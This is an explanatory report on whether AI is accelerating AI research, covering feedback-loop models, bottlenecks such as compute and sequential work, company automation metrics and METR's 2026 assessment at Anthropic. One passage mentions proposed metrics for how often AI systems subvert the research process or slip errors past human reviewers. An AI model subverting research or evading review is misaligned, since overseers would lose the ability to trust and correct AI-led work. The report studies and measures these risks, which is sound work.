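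They take the first response, r, to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They base the second on the ECI, where each doubling of training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points across many models. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency produces the same gain.

One extra ECI point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, which takes about 15% more research when r is 1. To sustain the loop, a model that scores one point higher must increase the lab's research effort by at least 15%.

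Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Their baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold at which AI progress speeds itself up would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

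The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. A July entry in METR's *Notes* argues only that individual researchers at Anthropic are plausibly more than twice as productive, based on the company's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day. Doubled productivity would come to about 4% per point. Research effort would also rise less than the engineers' productivity, because research takes compute as well as labour.

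A recent surge could also reverse the result, and an average over 16 points would not show it. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

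The threshold could also be wrong. It uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but the highest estimate the paper lists is tenfold. Changing only that number in the formula raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would exceed. Newer data on research inputs could raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

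The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration in mid-2026, but better evidence about what AI companies should measure.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. In Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

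A lab needs its AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If it only gets more capable, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

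Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) by combining the growth in METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random, progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws.

The 49% result is close to even because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The simulation doesn't include shortages of compute for training or experiments, which are some of the main reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate.

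### Fast progress without self-amplification

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, similar to the *k* of Fermi's reactor. This number compares how much a small improvement in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder the next improvement has become.

Only part of the potential benefit reaches the next generation of models, because some of AI's ideas fail testing or wait for someone to review them. A lab could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at checking and using AI's work, even if the model stays the same and people are still involved.

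In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra money, staff and chips speed up progress but don't change the reproduction number. Rapidly rising benchmark scores alone therefore can't show that AI progress has become self-amplifying.

Labs also learn from each other, so the industry as a whole can be above the threshold even when every lab is below it. Suppose each improvement at one of two labs leads to 0.7 of an improvement in that lab's next generation and 0.4 at its rival. Across both labs, one improvement leads to 1.1 in the next generation, then 1.21, and the number keeps growing. If the labs stopped learning from each other, the same improvement would lead to only 0.7, then 0.49.

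The time needed to complete one cycle of the loop limits how fast improvements can multiply, however much research a lab does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Cutting the generation time to three months would raise that limit to about fivefold.

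## What could hold the feedback loop back

In Jones's equation, a fully automated lab keeps speeding up as long as r is above 1, but the equation includes only researchers and software. A real lab also needs chips for experiments, training data, and time for work that can't happen all at once. Until automation is complete, it needs people too. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input that more AI labour can't replace.

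### Chips for experiments

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI then multiplies its research labour by a thousand. If every advance takes one researcher and one experiment, labour and compute are perfect complements, and the lab advances no faster because it can still run only 100 experiments a month. But if the extra labour can make up for the shortage of experiments by designing better ones, labour and compute are at least partly substitutes, and research speeds up.

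Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The table uses their standard formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, to show how much research effort grows when only labour increases.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
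| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many AIs the lab runs. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a fixed team of humans would make discoveries faster and faster, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of that increase relative to the price change gave an estimated σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

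Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs, they become more expensive as those runs grow. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests they couldn't replace them with labor. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

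The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu don't know whether to count raw compute or frontier-sized experiments. The data on raw compute are better, but even that result is fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

The result for experiments has a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

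AI might also get around a shortage of chips by learning more from small experiments. If a trial a thousandth the size of a frontier run were just as informative, a lab could run a thousand trials with the compute needed for one frontier run. But that would be a one-time gain, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments for progress to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small trials, but that these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

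Even a severe shortage of chips might only delay an intelligence explosion. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting capabilities work to 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027 would delay it by a year. Their estimate comes from a model, and nobody has tried such a limit.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

Compute could also hold back software progress in another way, because some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute they then needed.

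Together, all the improvements tested, including the transformer itself, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and models that use only some of their weights at a time brought the total to about 76 times.

But the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total is about 3,360, well short of 22,000. Measured logarithmically, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of that total.

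Growing compute is easy to mistake for better algorithms when a newer algorithm's advantage over an older one increases with scale. In a hypothetical series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer. A lab with a fixed stock of chips might also overlook an algorithm as important as the transformer, because it could look unimpressive in small trials.

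The effect on r could be large. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as yearly gains of 2.5-fold at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input triples every year, these gains give an r of 0.83 and 0.37, both below the threshold. But the findings cover only the main training run, and leave out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. The larger gains also depend on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million weights, tiny by modern standards.

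Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A lab without new chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that use its existing chips better, and academic labs already do this to some extent.

Recent experience at Anthropic also suggests that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, says that co-founder Sam McCandlish credits much of the recent gain in AI capabilities to better algorithms, not just more compute. It also quotes him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

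McCandlish's account is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. A run of 10²⁵ operations is well below his figure but more than 700 times the size of the 2023 runs in their calculation, so scale may still have contributed a lot. McCandlish also calls compute an important foundation of AI research and development. A lab can keep its final training runs modest and still need enormous numbers of chips for the research that determines what goes into them.

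### The tasks that are left

If AI could do 90 days of a 100-day research project instantly, the remaining work would still take ten days, which gives the tenfold cap on speedup that Thorstad described.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to science:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *S* is how many times faster AI makes it. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project runs only about 1.65 times as fast.

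The same thing happens inside AI companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's November report, estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gap arises because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require compute for experiments. Overall progress depends on bigger training runs and more data too.

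This dilution helps explain why estimates of the feedback loop's strength differ so much. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had to raise research effort by 15%, while engineers' productivity rose by about 9%. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, that 9% adds only 3% to research effort, a fifth of the required 15%. If engineers have become only twice as productive, rather than four times, the gain is about a tenth of what is required.

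The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. All of these figures describe a loop in which people still do much of the work, so they can't show what would happen after full automation.

The cap also rises as AI takes over more tasks, as it does in Tadepalli's model. If AI learns to do half of the remaining ten days of work, the maximum speed-up doubles to twenty times.

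Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but a lab might find ways to do less of the slow work and more of what AI does well. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks separately from the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them.

Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate. AI may get very good at improving some algorithms but not others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce growth spurts. If two necessary processes each use half of a lab's compute and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stalls until AI can improve the other one too.

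People still do some of the most valuable work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even a fully automated lab with plenty of chips would have to do some things one after another. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds.

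AI research has the same problem because the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be. Suppose a project involves six decisions in a row, each with ten options that can be tested together in a week. A lab that makes the decisions in order needs 60 experiments and six weeks. It could finish in one week by testing every combination at once, but this would take a million experiments, or a trillion if there were twelve decisions.

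Extra researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Two identical papers are worth little more than one, and copies of the same AI tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from replacing human teams with AI ones, followed by a new limit.

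In Trammell's model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelisation technology", the tools for dividing up and combining their work. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual calculation with r still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are developing, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may bring only a faster steady rate of progress.

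An r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Nobody has measured how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time to work on it, then recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

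METR has run a related test on NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents at first found cheap improvements to its training, but more or less stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run, and it measures the effect of spending more rather than of adding more agents at once.

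The main training run is probably the longest step that a lab can't split up, and it can take three months or more. A lab that needed a new three-month run for every generation could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its AIs came up with ideas. Chan and colleagues suggest that the lab could get around this by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient training to reach a given capability sooner.

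Post-training has already produced large gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), compared models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its main training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than either but scored only 137.

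So a lab can improve its models without waiting for a better main training run. But reinforcement learning also takes time, because a model has to attempt a task before it can learn from the result, and useful attempts may take longer as tasks get longer. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either workaround can help.

### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text for training is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers also pay experts to demonstrate good work, but experts may have little to show a model that outperforms them.

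Models can produce their own data for verifiable tasks, and AI research suits this method well. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it runs faster. In biology, an agent might have to wait for a laboratory experiment, which would be more expensive and give a noisier result.

How much data limits progress also depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found most of it lets models learn more from the same data, which would ease a data shortage. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really improvement in data. If he is right, some past gains will be hard to repeat, because a lab can throw out the worst of its web text only once. The supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning is easier to expand, and AI could help design them.

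A data shortage seems less likely to stop AI from improving AI research than to stop those improvements from reaching fields where feedback is slow.

### More chips and a bigger economy

All these limits are tightest when the stock of chips stays fixed, but a successful AI company would add more chips. Better models bring in more money, which buys more chips and data, which make the next models better. The stock of AI chips is already growing about 3.3-fold a year.

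Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out in 2026 how such loops combine. Progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough by itself, provided the loops reinforce each other enough. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper also shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even while some tasks remain hard to automate.

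Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI companies by adding the strength of the software loop to that of the loops that run through money. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. In their calibration, a 9% gain against a 15% threshold gives the software loop a strength of 0.6. For bigger training runs alone to supply the other 0.4, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise a company's chip budget by about 6%. If labour is a third of research effort, the software loop's strength is only 0.2, and the required budget increase is about 13%.

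AI companies might be able to keep buying more chips, since their revenue has been growing roughly threefold a year. But investors pay for much of their spending, so it is hard to tell how much each gain in capability adds to their budgets. An acceleration that needs more chips isn't self-sustaining in the strict sense, and would probably be slower than one driven by software alone, because new chips take longer to arrive than new software.

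Growth in compute may also slow. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Money is another limit. A budget of $1 trillion that tripled every year would reach $81 trillion after four years, more than half of what the world now produces annually.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate that growth in time horizons would slow in proportion to growth in compute. But their model assumes there can't be a software-driven explosion, so it shows how much a chip shortage would slow progress only if AI can't take over as the source of that progress.

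### Which limits have the best support

The best-supported limit is the work that AI can't yet do. This work necessarily limits how much AI can speed up research, and people still make some of the most important contributions. But AI progress is removing this limit more directly than any other. Compute is the second-best-supported limit. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that some past software gains depended on scale, but the evidence on whether labour can replace experiments is mixed.

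Training time ranks third. The main training runs take months, but post-training has produced large gains without better main runs. Data ranks below training time as a limit on AI research, though it would rank much higher for biology. Trammell's limit on parallel work has the least evidence for or against it, though it could matter most once a lab has millions of AI researchers.

Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis from the published report.

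## How much AI research AI can do by itself

The more AI research still needs people, the more they limit the feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work into engineering, which means writing code and keeping training runs going, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. AI has taken over much more of the engineering than of the research.

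### What the companies count

Code is the easiest part of AI's contribution to count. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR found that the company's pace had only about doubled.

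Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened without AI, so the fixes didn't save it four years of labour.

Counts of AI-written code are also consistent with very different views of where AI research is heading. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes some observers who took AI's growing role as a sign that full automation was coming and others who saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

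In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its overall research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Press reports put the share below 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level prompt, while people supervise.

This definition is almost identical to level 4 on the scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI breaks the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task, but a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, the person only corrects the AI's course and approves the result.

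The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research alone, or that people do the rest unaided. AI may do most of the labour on a level 3 task, so if many tasks moved from level 3 to level 4 during the summer, the share that Claude leads would have risen much more steeply than the amount of work it does.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff put in. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's total working time. Running time measures how much researchers use agents, but an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

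OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of help. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

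OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories and found that every kind of research work had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. The amount of output is a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. However, OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

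Agents seem especially good at fixing experiments that break. OpenAI's researchers now ask for help less often on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding its regular troubleshooting sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the problem to an obscure setting in about two hours, and Anthropic says this work would normally have taken two or three days.

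### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI is best at research tasks with a clear test of success, such as getting a crashed job to run again. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, though people might do much better with more time.

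Anthropic has also tried agents on a harder problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The study scored each method by how far it closed the gap between two results:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of this gap in roughly a week, and a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. If the weak supervisor had 60% accuracy and the strong model trained on correct answers had 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

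The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always check whether they were making progress. Their solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

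The study is good evidence that AI can do original work towards a goal that someone else has set and can measure. It cost $18,000, so a company could afford to repeat it on any problem that can be scored in the same way.

### Choosing what to study

Many research questions don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded what the agents wrote.

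One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for chips and full web access.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

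The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or made up, and they abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

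The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

More money might not have helped, since both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. Better criticism might not have helped either. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws the authors later raised, but they listed the serious ones alongside lots of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

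Developers could use a reliable AI reviewer's verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer was right never to accept a draft, but neither agent wrote a good paper, so nobody knows whether the reviewer would have recognised one.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But bias probably doesn't explain such low scores. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

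Before the tests, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who study AI for a living to predict the results. The median guess was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of them. That didn't happen, so most of them underestimated how well the agents would handle the engineering.

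Newer models have since faced similar tests. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the scientists judged the follow-ups to their own without knowing which model had written which. They still found many problems, making 133 criticisms about major weaknesses and another 73 about scientific quality and impact. These counts don't show how many of the follow-ups would have been accepted.

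*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which two AI models then reviewed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, which has lower standards than a main conference, but never clearly recommended any of them for the main conference. Muse Wonder recommended against main conference acceptance in all ten of its reviews.

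Both AI reviewers scored the papers much higher for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). AI reviews are weaker evidence than reviews by human experts, but the shadow evaluations also found competent work and unexciting ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after both papers and may do better.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when one of its researchers took an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then chose between the model's step and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

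Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. But choosing the next step in an investigation is much easier than choosing what to investigate for a week.

It is unclear how much AI's poor judgement would slow down a lab that had automated everything else. Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest almost instantly, research could go about twenty times faster, by Amdahl's law.

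This calculation assumes that the work AI takes over is as useful as it was when people did it. An agent that drops a good idea after one weak test wastes the chips it used and leaves behind a misleading result. People could catch such mistakes by supervising more closely, but then they would be doing more than 5% of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, their results matter less for the feedback loop than the supervision study does.

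### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, so asking researchers is not a reliable way to measure its effect. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, and randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them around 20% faster.

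The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the developers were using AI tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both results were statistically compatible with no effect.

METR (2026) said in February that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, which were the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

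Agents also make time harder to measure. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, so it isn't obvious how many hours the first task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. As AI becomes more useful, it will be harder to find people willing to work without it.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one day instead of ten, and the dashboard saves the project one day of work. The researcher has worked ten times as fast but produced only a normal day's value.

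Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure has the same problems, since it is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about their output. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, warns that surveys like this rarely get well-calibrated answers. It also says Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

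### Better indicators

Companies could publish data that don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, some of which a company could draw from records it already keeps. One is how researchers spend their time. If AI is taking over coding and experiments, researchers should be spending more of the day choosing projects and checking results.

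Another metric is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of staff. This share should rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for bigger training runs. The paper therefore recommends reading the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work.

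The paper also suggests recording how often AI systems subvert the research process and how many of their errors get past human reviewers. Unlike a figure such as 26%, these numbers would show whether people still understand and control AI-led research. Companies may not want to publish all of them, so some could go only to auditors or governments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts part of this into practice. It covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors so they can monitor these numbers.

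Epoch AI warns that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks on its list, such as summarising results in a memo, exist only because people need to keep each other informed. AI might also make progress in ways that are nothing like human research, which a list based on how people work today would miss.

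## Whether AI progress has already sped up

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. METR tested this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with data on training efficiency, compute and staff numbers. It also read internal documents about research that AI had done by itself and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic ruled out some sensitive topics in the interviews and refused a few requests for data.

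The main evidence that METR could publish is a graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the graph includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Since October 2025, scores have risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

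The estimated speed-up depends partly on the unreleased models. Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out. According to Rodriguez, almost every version gave a speed-up of about two.

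Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, a wider range than the confidence interval. They had expected any large acceleration to be difficult, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from adding compute.

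METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up today, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The public evidence for this figure is thin. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, and one researcher told METR that people now find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which work. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

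The stronger evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. Even the full report might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

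METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this finding. Even if the finding is right, bottlenecks could still slow progress.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress. To meet it, progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

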